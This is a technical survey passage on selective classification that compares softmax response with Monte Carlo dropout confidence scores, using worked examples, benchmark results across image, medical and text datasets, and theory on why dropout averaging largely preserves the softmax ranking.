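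A spread that is too wide by the same factor everywhere does not harm abstention, because the ranking stays the same. Abstention could suffer if the spread fails to grow where training data are missing, since unfamiliar inputs would then get the same confidence as familiar ones. These experiments weaken the theoretical reason to expect a good ranking, but they do not show that the ranking is bad, because they did not test how well dropout ranks classification errors.

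### Five scores from the same passes

Let $\bar p_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_j^{(t)}$ be the average probability of class $j$ over the $T$ passes, and let $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ be the entropy of a probability vector. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for two classes is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

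Suppose five passes on a two-class input give the top class probabilities of .90, .80, .95, .70 and .85. The table shows five scores for this input, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class.

| Score | Formula | Value | Sign of greater confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-mean response | $\max_j \bar p_j$ | .84 | higher |
| Entropy of the mean | $H(\bar p)$ | .440 | lower |
| Expected entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$ | .412 | lower |
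| Mutual information | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$ | .028 | lower |
| Top-class variance | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{\hat y}^{(t)} - \bar p_{\hat y})^2$ | .0074 | lower |

The individual passes have entropies of .325, .500, .199, .611 and .423, which average .412. The squared distances from the mean of .84 add up to .037, and dividing by five gives the variance. Some software divides by $T - 1$ instead, which gives .00925 but doesn't affect the ranking of inputs if they all have the same number of passes.

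Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual passes. It is commonly taken to represent aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Mutual information measures how much the passes disagree, and it represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the correct model weights. The entropy of the mean is the sum of the two. These readings depend on the Bayesian interpretation, but computing the scores does not require it.

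If all five passes had given .84, the MC-mean response and the entropy of the mean would be unchanged, but the mutual information and the variance would both be zero. They would also be zero if every pass had given .50, so ranking by either one alone would put a 50/50 prediction among the most confident.

Ignoring natural ambiguity is a weakness in a score used for abstention, because ambiguous inputs also cause errors. It is an advantage for some other purposes, such as detecting images altered to fool a classifier, the task Smith and Gal (2018) address in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*.

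With two classes, the MC-mean response and the entropy of the mean always rank inputs in the same order of confidence. With three or more, they can disagree. For example, MC-mean response ranks an input with averaged probabilities of (.52, .24, .24) above one with (.50, .49, .01) because its maximum is higher, but entropy ranks it below because its entropy is also higher, at 1.03 compared with 0.74.

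Researchers use the name "MC dropout" for several of these scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the negative of the top-class variance, and *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes the method as measuring variance over several runs. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) and Tran and colleagues use the MC-mean response. *TCP_α* (2026), a study of music classification, uses the negative entropy of the mean. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a study of inputs unlike the training data, uses mutual information. If "MC dropout" matches softmax response with one of these scores, that is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

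Papers also differ in which score they call "epistemic" uncertainty. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the term for the variance across passes. Smith and Gal use it for the mutual information, and Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, use it for the entropy of the averaged output. In the five-pass example, these three values are .0074, .028 and .440. The entropy would still be .440 if all five passes had returned the average output, so it does not isolate disagreement between passes.

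### Variance as an approximation to mutual information

Variance and mutual information both measure disagreement between passes, and a second-order expansion shows how they are related. The second derivative of $-p \ln p$ is $-1/p$. Expanding the entropy of each pass around the mean probabilities therefore gives

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \sum_j \frac{\mathrm{Var}_j}{2\,\bar p_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_j$ is the variance of class $j$'s probability across the passes. With two classes both variances are equal, because the probabilities sum to one. In the example, the approximation gives

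$$\frac{.0074}{2 \times .84} + \frac{.0074}{2 \times .16} = .0044 + .0231 = .0275,$$

which is close to the exact value of .0282.

Smith and Gal derived a similar relation to explain why variance, which they considered an ad hoc measure, worked well for detecting altered images. They replaced $\ln p$ with $p - 1$, and their leading term is the plain sum of the variances, without the weights $1/(2\bar p_j)$. In the example, this sum is .0148, about half the exact mutual information. The approximation is accurate only for probabilities near 1. At $p = .16$, $p - 1$ is −0.84, while $\ln p$ is −1.83.

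The missing weights can affect the ranking. For two classes, the weighted formula simplifies to $\mathrm{Var}/(2\bar p(1 - \bar p))$, so the same variance counts for more when the average is close to 0 or 1. Consider these two inputs, each with five passes:

| Top-class probabilities | Mean | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| .68, .52, .60, .68, .52 | .600 | .0051 | .011 |
| .99, .99, .99, .99, .90 | .972 | .0013 | .018 |

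The second input is more certain by variance but less certain by mutual information, because a fall in one class's probability from .99 to .90 makes the other class ten times as probable.

Such reversals may be uncommon on real data. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compares mutual information with the standard deviation across passes, which ranks inputs exactly as the variance does. For MC dropout, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was between 0.85 and 0.98. This statistic is the share of input pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so without ties the two scores agree on between 92% and 99% of pairs. The result does not extend to the MC-mean response, which depends on how confident the passes are as well as how much they disagree.

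### Scoring the prediction or replacing it

A selective classifier can take its answer from the ordinary pass and use dropout only to compute the confidence score, or it can also take its answer from the probabilities averaged over the dropout passes.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use dropout only for scoring. They start from a trained classifier and look for a good rule for rejecting its predictions. Softmax response and MC dropout therefore score the same predictions, and the error rate at full coverage is the same for both. Any difference between their risk-coverage curves comes from how they rank those predictions.

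When the system answers from the ordinary pass, the MC-mean response can be the probability of a different class. If the ordinary pass gives two classes probabilities of .51 and .49, while the dropout average gives .48 and .52, the system answers with the first class, but the MC-mean response is .52, the average probability of the second. Using $\bar p_{\hat y}$, the average probability of the class the system reports, avoids this mismatch.

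If the averaged output also determines the predicted class, accuracy can change. In the same example, the prediction would switch to the second class. The curves for softmax response and MC dropout may then have different error rates at full coverage, and a difference in AURC can come from accuracy as well as from how the scores rank the predictions.

Barton and colleagues used the averaged output for prediction when they classified the light spectra of stars and galaxies. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.6% on data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, and from 92.8% to 93.9% on simulated data for a forthcoming survey. Even if the confidence scores were random, the first improvement would reduce AURC from .085 to .074. However, they trained the ordinary network without dropout, so the gains may come from training with dropout, averaging the passes, or both. An ordinary pass through the dropout-trained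 network would separate these effects.

In other cases, averaging hardly changes the predictions. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection from sound recordings, reports that the mean of 20 dropout passes was close to the ordinary output and that classification performance was essentially unchanged. A comparison should therefore report accuracy at full coverage alongside the selective results, and preferably apply both confidence scores to the same fixed set of predictions.

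### Dropout rate, placement and number of passes

When the dropout rate $r$ is zero, every pass is identical, the MC-mean response equals softmax response, and the mutual information and variance are zero. If the weights are fixed and the network divides the outputs it keeps by $1 - r$, the variance that dropout adds to a unit's output is proportional to $r/(1 - r)$. A rate of 0.5 therefore adds nine times as much variance as a rate of 0.1.

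Training can offset some of this difference by adjusting the weights. In their carbon dioxide experiment with tanh units, Gal and Ghahramani found that networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training but almost indistinguishable spreads at the end.

Dropout rates vary widely. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for LeNet but 0.05 and 0.005 for regression networks with only 50 hidden units. Barton and colleagues tried a grid of values, found that accuracy was highest for rates between 0.08 and 0.18, and settled on 0.125. The rate that gives the highest accuracy may not give the best ranking of errors, so for abstention it would make more sense to choose the rate by comparing risk-coverage curves on validation data.

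Where dropout is applied determines which parts of the network can vary between passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply it only in the last fully connected layer, so the passes share the features from earlier layers and differ only in how they use them. Barton and colleagues apply it after every batch normalisation step (a rescaling of a layer's outputs), so the features can vary too. Djupskås and colleagues apply it only in the hidden layers. They avoid the input because there are very few input values and removing one could disrupt the data, and the output because noise there makes the spread harder to interpret.

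Labach and colleagues explain that switching off isolated positions in a convolutional layer has little effect, because neighbouring positions are highly correlated and carry nearly the same information. Spatial dropout addresses this by removing whole feature maps, the grids of outputs that each respond to one kind of pattern. Some networks contain no dropout layers, so their users must add one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* adds a dropout layer before the last layer of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier.

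Unlike the softmax response score, the Monte Carlo dropout score has random error, which shrinks as the number of passes grows. In the five-pass example, the sample standard deviation of the top-class probability is about .096, so the standard error of the mean is about .043 with 5 passes, .022 with 20 and .010 with 100. If an input's long-run average is close to the threshold, the model could answer on one run and abstain on the next. Reusing the same masks makes the decision repeatable, but the score still contains the error from that set of masks.

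Mutual information and variance also tend to be too low with few passes, by a fraction of roughly $1/T$. With five passes the shortfall is about 20%, but it is similar for every input, so it has little effect on the ranking. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their regression plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. The cough study and *Don't Collapse Your Features* both used 20.

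The added cost depends on where the dropout begins. Everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on each pass, so the system needs to compute it only once:

$$\text{cost} = C_{\text{before}} + T \times C_{\text{after}}.$$

If dropout begins near the input, 20 passes require almost 20 times the computation of one. If it affects only a final layer that accounts for 1% of the computation, the total is $0.99 + 20 \times 0.01 = 1.19$ times that of a single pass. In the modified ResNet-18, the final layer needs only 5,120 multiplications per pass, so repeating it 20 times adds little computation. A program that runs the whole network 20 times doesn't get this saving.

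Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel and so take no longer than a single pass. This requires enough spare hardware and does not reduce the total computation.

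## How closely the two match on standard benchmarks

Softmax response and MC dropout often produce nearly the same risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv reported this for two image datasets in 2017, and most later comparisons on similar data agree. However, the studies use different dropout scores and different measures, and "perform similarly" can mean several things.

### Equal risk, shared errors and identical rankings

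Two confidence scores for the same set of predictions can match in three ways:

- Equal risk: at every coverage, the answered inputs have the same error rate under both scores.
- Same errors rejected: at every coverage, both scores reject the same wrong predictions.
- Same ranking: both scores put all the inputs in the same order.

Suppose a classifier labels inputs a, b, c and d correctly and e and f incorrectly. The table ranks the six inputs by each of three scores, with the most confident at the top.

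| Rank | Score A | Score B | Score C | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | 0 |
| 2 | b | c | a | 0 |
| 3 | e (wrong) | f (wrong) | e (wrong) | 1/3 |
| 4 | c | b | d | 1/4 |
| 5 | d | a | c | 1/5 |
| 6 | f (wrong) | e (wrong) | f (wrong) | 1/3 |

All three scores rank wrong predictions third and sixth, so their risk-coverage curves are identical. But Scores A and B order 11 of the 15 pairs of inputs differently. If the system rejects one input, Score A removes the error on f and Score B removes the error on e. Scores A and C reject the same errors at every coverage but rank the correct predictions differently.

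If the two scores rank inputs identically, they reject the same errors and so have equal risk. However, they can have equal risk while rejecting different errors, and they can reject the same errors while ranking inputs differently.

The difference matters when a system could use both scores. A system that rejects any input that Score A or Score B ranks last would answer a, b, c and d without errors. A system that answers four inputs using Score A alone makes one error. Two scores with equal curves can therefore replace each other, but using both can still reduce errors.

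### The CIFAR results of 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv trained the convolutional network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They computed both scores for the same predictions from each trained network, using the negative top-class variance as the dropout score. The two risk-coverage curves were nearly identical on each dataset. On ImageNet, softmax response was clearly better, and *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found the same with other networks.

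These results suggest that the two scores give equal risk on CIFAR, but they may reject different images, since a risk-coverage curve does not show which images were rejected. The results also come from an older generation of classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network was 93.5% accurate, while the vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues tested five years later was 98.8% accurate and made fewer than a fifth as many errors.

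Geifman and El-Yaniv used only softmax response in the rest of their paper, which sets thresholds with a statistical guarantee, because of its advantage on ImageNet. Their procedure searches for a threshold on labelled images that the network has not trained on. At each step it counts the errors among the accepted images and uses that count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. On CIFAR-10, with a 2% limit on the error rate and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the system answered 84.7% of fresh test images with an error rate of 1.5%. On CIFAR-100, with a 10% limit, it answered 59.5% with an error rate of 9.4%.

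The procedure accepts any confidence score and uses it only to rank the images. Two scores with identical risk-coverage curves on the labelled images would receive the same guarantee at the same coverage, even if they rejected different errors.

### SelectiveNet's comparison with 100 passes

Geifman and El-Yaniv published exact figures two years later in *SelectiveNet* (2019). The paper introduced a network that learns when to abstain and used softmax response and MC dropout as baselines. Both baselines scored the predictions of a separately trained VGG-16 network. The dropout score was based on the variance over 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.5. The table gives the selective risk in percent.

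| Coverage | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, dropout | SVHN, softmax | SVHN, dropout | Cats vs. Dogs, softmax | Cats vs. Dogs, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.58 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.78 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

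On CIFAR-10, softmax response beats Monte Carlo dropout at every coverage below 100%, but never by more than 0.04 percentage points. At 90% coverage the system answers 9,000 test images, so the 0.03-point gap amounts to about three images. On SVHN the gap never exceeds 0.01 points.

Cats vs. Dogs is the exception. At 80% coverage, the lowest tested, the dropout score has a risk of 0.55%, compared with 0.68% for softmax response. The test set has 5,000 images, so these risks correspond to about 22 and 27 errors among 4,000 answers. The gap is larger than the reported margins of 0.02 and 0.05 points, so it may be real, but it amounts to only about five images.

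These figures also limit how much the two scores can disagree about which errors to reject. Let $E$ be the number of errors at full coverage, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the numbers of errors that remain among the answers under each score. Then

$$\text{errors rejected by both scores} \ge E - A_1 - A_2.$$

The CIFAR-10 network makes about 679 errors on 10,000 images. At 90% coverage, 260 errors remain under softmax response and 263 under dropout. Each score therefore rejects roughly 417 errors, and at least 156 of them must be the same. At 70% coverage, where the risks are 0.42% and 0.43%, each rejects about 649 errors, and at least 620 must be the same. At 95% coverage, the error counts do not guarantee any overlap.

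The two scores can therefore have nearly equal risks at high coverage while rejecting quite different errors. At low coverage both reject nearly all the errors, so the errors they reject must be almost the same. This would be true of any two scores that reject nearly all the errors, and it does not show that these two rank the images similarly.

A match at equal coverage also depends on how the experimenter sets the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a softmax threshold that gave 75% coverage on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the system answered only 64.2% of the test images. Networks are usually more confident about images they have trained on. Two scores with the same curve could appear to differ if thresholds set this way missed the target coverage by different amounts.

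Although the two baselines match closely, both leave room for improvement. SelectiveNet had a risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, about half a percentage point below both, although Feng and colleagues' work suggests that much of this advantage came from better classification. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) report improving both baselines by using copies of the network saved earlier in training. On CIFAR-100, the softmax ranking of the 5,000 most confident images improved and then worsened during training, and the final network was among the worst at ranking them. Both baselines normally use the final network, so they may share some of its mistakes.

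### Separating confidence from accuracy

Many comparisons are confounded because the dropout system may also be a better classifier. Suppose an ordinary network makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs and a dropout system makes 80. Each abstains on 100 inputs, which include 60% of its errors. The ordinary network then makes 40 errors in 900 answers, a risk of 4.4%, while the dropout system makes 32, a risk of 3.6%. The dropout system has lower risk at the same coverage even though its confidence score is no better at finding errors.

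The difference in accuracy can come from training or from averaging. Training with dropout can produce a better network even if dropout is turned off at test time. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that some earlier studies took their softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout, so any benefit of training with dropout counted in MC dropout's favor. Averaging the passes can also change the predicted classes, which may have happened in Barton and colleagues' work on astronomical spectra.

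Averaging can have very little effect on accuracy. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a study of brain tumour segmentation, compared dropout with ordinary inference on scans from 126 patients. The two methods' Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true tumour regions on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.01 for both networks and all three tumour regions.

#### One dropout-trained network for both scores

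Bernhardt and colleagues removed the effect of training by computing both scores from the same dropout-trained networks. These networks had a dropout layer after every layer of weights, with a rate of 0.1 chosen on validation data. The researchers switched dropout off for softmax response, and left it on for MC dropout, averaging ten passes. More passes brought no notable improvement.

One study tested nine kinds of confidence score on six medical datasets: tissue slides of the colon, microscope images of kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. It mainly used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, training each network five times per task. It measured error-detection AUROC and the share of errors a system misses when it rejects 20% of correct predictions.

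No method, including MC dropout, was consistently better than softmax response across the datasets. Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the AUROC comparison using two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, and reached the same conclusion.

They chose AUROC because risk-coverage curves also reflect the classifier's accuracy. On the kidney cells, for example, a single network was 66.3% accurate and an ensemble of three was 68.2% accurate. If both had an error-detection AUROC of 0.75, the formula for AUGRC given earlier would yield 0.113 for the single network and 0.105 for the ensemble. The ensemble would appear about 7% better with no improvement in ordering. In the experiments, ensembles were more accurate than a single network but not consistently better at detecting errors.

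MC dropout changed classification performance much less. The table gives accuracy for the first four datasets and the AUROC for distinguishing the two classes in the two binary datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary pass | Average of ten dropout passes |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT | .902 | .902 |
| Colon tissue | .838 | .832 |
| Kidney cells | .663 | .664 |
| Breast ultrasound | .740 | .740 |
| Chest X-rays | .871 | .873 |
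| Retina photographs | .899 | .899 |

The largest change in accuracy, a loss of 0.006 on the colon tissue, is smaller than the variation between training runs, so accuracy can hardly explain the result. Averaging can change a few individual predictions, however, so the two scores are not necessarily evaluated on exactly the same errors.

The study found no consistent advantage for dropout, but this does not show that the two scores are equal on each dataset. Because AUROC summarises the whole ranking in one number, scores with equal values can still differ in their risk at a particular coverage and in which errors they reject. The dropout rate of 0.1 also makes a match more likely, because weak noise leaves the averaged output close to the ordinary one. However, the two scores matched similarly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the 2019 experiments, which used a rate of 0.5, so weak noise does not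 fully explain the match.

#### Fixed predictions and different scores

In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods for deep-learning based image classification*, Cattelan and Silva (2022) compared several confidence scores on the same predictions. They trained ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged ten dropout passes to get one set of predictions, and ranked those predictions with each score.

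They conclude that "softmax response" is as good as or better than most other scores over much of the curve. In their dropout experiments, however, the term means the largest probability after averaging ten passes, which is the MC-mean response. They found that the MC-mean response ranks predictions at least as well as mutual information or variance, but they did not show that one ordinary pass is as good as ten dropout passes.

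Cattelan and Silva also compared the dropout system with a single ordinary network. Accuracy was about the same, but the dropout system was better at rejecting errors, especially with the Wide ResNet. This gap is evidence that the two methods do not match exactly, and differences in accuracy do not explain it.

The advantage could come from averaging or from training, since the ordinary network was a separate model. Bernhardt and colleagues ran the same networks with dropout on and off and found no consistent benefit from averaging on medical images, which makes training a plausible explanation for the CIFAR result. But the datasets and networks differ, so running the same test on CIFAR would give more direct evidence.

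The choice among dropout scores can matter more than the choice between dropout and softmax response. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, computed two scores from the same 30 dropout passes. On a measure of selective prediction where lower is better, entropy scored 0.249 and mutual information scored 0.425. Mutual information does not account for errors that come from ambiguous images. A researcher who used only mutual information could have concluded that MC dropout is a poor method for abstention.

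### Text classification at a fraction of the cost

Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, compared the two approaches on five datasets: newsgroup posts, Amazon reviews, film reviews, short sentences expressing a sentiment, and Wikipedia text that might need a citation. They used two convolutional networks, one with word representations from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, and the other with representations from BERT, which takes context into account. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran 50 passes with dropout active only in the final dropout layer, at a rate of 0.5.

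They removed the least certain texts and measured macro F1 on the rest. F1 combines the share of a class's texts that the system finds with the share of the system's answers for that class that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. The procedure tests whether the two confidence scores perform equally well at equal coverage, using F1 instead of the error rate.

One of their dropout scores is the entropy of the vote shares, where each pass votes for one class. If 45 passes choose one class and 5 choose another, the shares are .9 and .1 and the entropy is .325. If all 50 agree, the entropy is zero, no matter how confident each pass is. Another score uses the probabilities averaged over the passes. The table gives the results for BERT on the newsgroup posts.

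| Texts removed | Softmax response | Vote entropy | Averaged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .8576 | .8591 | .8591 |
| 10% | .9072 | .9050 | .8985 |
| 20% | .9452 | .9390 | .9225 |
| 30% | .9620 | .9584 | .9406 |
| 40% | .9742 | .9703 | .9487 |

Softmax response is slightly behind vote entropy before any texts are removed and slightly ahead at every step afterward. With GloVe, vote entropy is ahead throughout, but by less than .0015. Holm and colleagues reasonably describe the two scores as performing about the same.

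They also describe the MC-mean response as almost on par with vote entropy, but the figures do not support this. After removing 40% of the texts, its F1 is .0513 short of a perfect score, compared with .0258 for softmax response. The gap is even larger with GloVe. This is surprising because the MC-mean response often performs well elsewhere. The cause may be how they reduced the averaged probabilities to a single number, since their formula for the score gives a vector.

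A separate test varied the number of dropout passes averaged for each prediction on the newsgroup posts. Macro F1 was .8212 with one dropout pass, .8623 with 10 and .8573 with 1,000, compared with .8576 for one ordinary pass with all units on. Averaging recovered the performance lost by switching off units, but the gain over an ordinary pass seen at 10 passes was gone at 1,000.

Holm and colleagues report that dropout takes at least ten times as much computation as softmax response. From their timings, the ratios work out to 12 for the Amazon reviews, 36 for the film reviews and 84 for the newsgroup posts. The ratio is 272 for the short sentences, but 50 passes should not take much more than 50 times as long as one, so some of this must be software overhead. Calculating the vote entropy added 12 seconds on the newsgroup posts, where the ordinary pass took about a hundredth of a second. Counting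 votes is simple, so better code could probably reduce this time greatly.

Despite the similar results, Holm and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the better choice in critical settings such as health care, partly because softmax response became much more overconfident than dropout when they added random noise to the BERT representations. That is a difference in calibration, but abstention depends on ranking, and they did not report whether dropout also ranked the noisy texts better.

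### Larger benchmarks and newer networks

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, ran a much broader comparison of 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. MC dropout is not one of the 18, so the benchmark does not test whether it matches softmax response. The results do show that softmax response is a strong baseline.

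Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's selective error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. The table gives the average ratio, where lower is better, for softmax response and for an ensemble that averages the softmax responses of ten networks.

| Task | Target coverage | Softmax response | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 99% | .488 | .485 |
| Two classes | 70% | .363 | .365 |
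| More than two classes | 99% | .197 | .182 |
| More than two classes | 70% | .127 | .117 |

These were the two best methods overall. The ensemble always had the best average rank, but at each coverage at least seven other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. This does not prove that the methods perform equally well, particularly since the study used one train-test split of each dataset and did not measure variation between training runs. Even so, many methods designed specifically for abstention did not clearly improve on a threshold applied to the ordinary softmax output, so it would not be surprising if MC dropout didn't either.

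Two reasonable confidence scores that start from similar accuracy do not always produce curves as similar as those of softmax response and MC dropout on CIFAR. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares MC dropout with test-time augmentation, which runs altered copies of an image through the network and measures how much the outputs vary. With no abstention, the Dice scores were 0.764 for dropout and 0.768 for augmentation. After each method deferred its least certain 10% of pixels, the scores were 0.778 and 0.849.

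Recent studies offer little direct evidence of how closely the two scores match on current architectures. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* describes both scores but reports results only for softmax response. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, tested MC dropout on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 that classify brain scans as showing one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. With 20 passes, deferring the most uncertain 5% of 1,112 test images raised accuracy from about 96% to 98% for both networks. The AURC was 0.0102 for the transformer and 0.0105 for the ResNet.

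Sharma argues that confidence estimates from a single pass cannot identify likely errors. The evidence is that an earlier version of the system had an extra output trained to predict the system's confidence, and that output collapsed to a nearly constant value. Softmax response also needs only one pass, but it comes from the classification output and does not have this problem. In Sharma's results, its calibration was close to that of the output averaged over 20 dropout passes. The expected calibration error on the transformer was 0.066 for the ordinary pass and 0.070 for dropout, and on the ResNet it was 0.072 and 0.074. Sharma reports AURC only for dropout entropy, so the results do not show whether the 20 passes improved abstention.

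The results also show why a direct comparison should use the same trained network for both scores. Across five training runs of the ResNet, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.7%, but AURC ranged from 0.0027 to 0.0204. If softmax response were measured on one run and MC dropout on another, this variation could easily hide a small difference between the scores or create a false one. Sharma's networks would allow a better test with only one ordinary pass per image and no further training.

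## Why dropout noise mostly preserves the softmax ranking

Randomly switching off units makes the logits vary from pass to pass, but their average stays at or near the logits of the ordinary pass. Averaging the resulting probabilities makes every prediction less confident. If inputs with similar margins lose a similar amount of confidence, the ranking hardly changes. The argument is simplest with two classes and dropout only before the last layer, which is where Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it.

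The last layer computes the logit margin as a sum. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of feature $i$, which is the feature's value times the difference between its weights for the two classes. With dropout rate $r$, the ordinary pass and a dropout pass give the margins

$$m = \sum_i c_i, \qquad M = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{1-r}\, c_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 0 with probability $r$ and 1 otherwise. A constant bias term may be added to both. The average of $M$ over all masks is exactly $m$. The probability of the top class is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$ on the ordinary pass and $\sigma(M)$ on a dropout pass.

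### Geometric and arithmetic averages

The ordinary pass already gives an average over all the masks. *Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013) proved that $\sigma(m)$ is the normalised geometric mean of the masked predictions. The normalised geometric mean is the geometric mean of the top class's probabilities divided by the sum of the geometric means for both classes.

On each pass, the ratio of the top class's probability to the other class's is $e^M$. The ratio of their geometric means is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is $e^m$, where $m$ is the average of $M$. Rescaling the two means to sum to one therefore gives $\sigma(m)$ for the top class.

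MC dropout takes the ordinary arithmetic mean instead. Suppose two features contribute 2 and 1 to a margin of 3, and the dropout rate is one half. Each contribution that survives is doubled, so there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Features kept | Margin | Top-class probability |
|---|---|---|
| both | 6 | .998 |
| first only | 4 | .982 |
| second only | 2 | .881 |
| neither | 0 | .500 |

The geometric means are .810 for the top class and .040 for the other. Normalising them gives .953 for the top class, which is $\sigma(3)$, the softmax response. The arithmetic mean for the top class is .840. The same identity holds for any number of classes, because the logarithm of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits.

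Baldi and Sadowski also estimated the gap between the two averages. If $E$ is the arithmetic mean and $V$ is the variance across masks, then

$$E - \text{normalised geometric mean} \approx \frac{V(1 - 2E)}{1 - 2V}.$$

For $E$ above one half the gap is negative, so the arithmetic mean is the less confident of the two. The formula gets the direction right but can badly understate the size, giving .030 in the example when the true gap is .112. It expands around a probability of one half, and most predictions are far from that. In *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* (2014), the same researchers also expand around the mean, which gives $V(1-2E)/(2E(1-E) - V)$ and a much better estimate of .121.

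They conclude that the gap is always small, with a limit of about .19, but this limit comes from the expansion around one half and does not hold for every kind of noise. Their later paper gives a case where the gap approaches 1. For example, if the margin is −10 on nine passes in ten and +1,000 on the tenth, the average margin is 91. The ordinary pass then gives a probability of almost 1, while the arithmetic mean is only .1. Real networks probably don't behave this way, but the example shows that the match depends on the noise being moderate.

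Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, computed both averages exactly instead of sampling. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten units each, small enough to run under all 1,048,576 possible masks. On seven two-class tasks, with 50 networks for each, the ordinary pass and the true geometric mean did not differ significantly in error rate. The error rates of the geometric and arithmetic means never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points.

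These results show that the averages usually give the same class. With two classes, the error rate depends only on whether each average is above or below one half, so it cannot show whether .953 and .840 have the same rank. Their ranks depend on how much the averaging lowers the confidence of the other inputs.

### Dropout as a temperature for each input

When many features contribute to the margin, $M$ approximately follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and some standard deviation $s$. The average of $\sigma(M)$ has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

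$$\text{MC-mean response} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi s^2}{8}}.$$

The curve $\sigma$ closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with variance $8/\pi$. Averaging that curve over normal noise with variance $s^2$ produces another cumulative normal curve, with variance $8/\pi + s^2$. The new curve is wider by a factor of $\tau$, which is equivalent to dividing every margin by $\tau$.

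*Bayesian Dropout* (2015) applies this approximation to dropout in logistic regression. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, use it to replace sampling in neural networks and point out that $\tau$ acts as a temperature that depends on each input's noise. This temperature is 1 without noise, 1.18 when $s = 1$ and 1.86 when $s = 2.5$.

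None of these papers examines how averaging changes the ranking of inputs. The conclusions about ranking here are derived from the papers' formulas and are not published theorems, so they are only as reliable as their premises.

If $s$ is the same for every input, so is $\tau$, and the ranking does not change. For two classes, this holds even without the approximation, because a larger margin always leads to a larger average probability when the noise has the same distribution for every input.

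Two inputs can swap places if their noise differs enough:

| Input | Margin | $s$ | Softmax response | $\tau$ | MC-mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | .953 | 1.86 | .834 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | .881 | 1.05 | .871 |

Softmax response ranks A above B, but the MC-mean response reverses the order. Numerical integration gives .837 for A and .871 for B, so the approximation did not cause the reversal.

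This swap requires a large difference in noise. If B stays the same, A falls below it only when A's $s$ exceeds about 1.94, nearly four times B's. Inputs with similar margins swap much more easily. For example, if one input has a margin of 2.9 and an $s$ of 1, an input with a margin of 3 falls below it once the second input's $s$ exceeds about 1.12.

Dropout should therefore reorder many close neighbours in the ranking but few inputs that are far apart. A swap between neighbours affects selective risk only if one prediction is right and the other is wrong, and only at coverages where the system accepts only one of the two. This could explain why two scores produce nearly identical risk-coverage curves even though their rankings differ in many places.

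#### More than two classes

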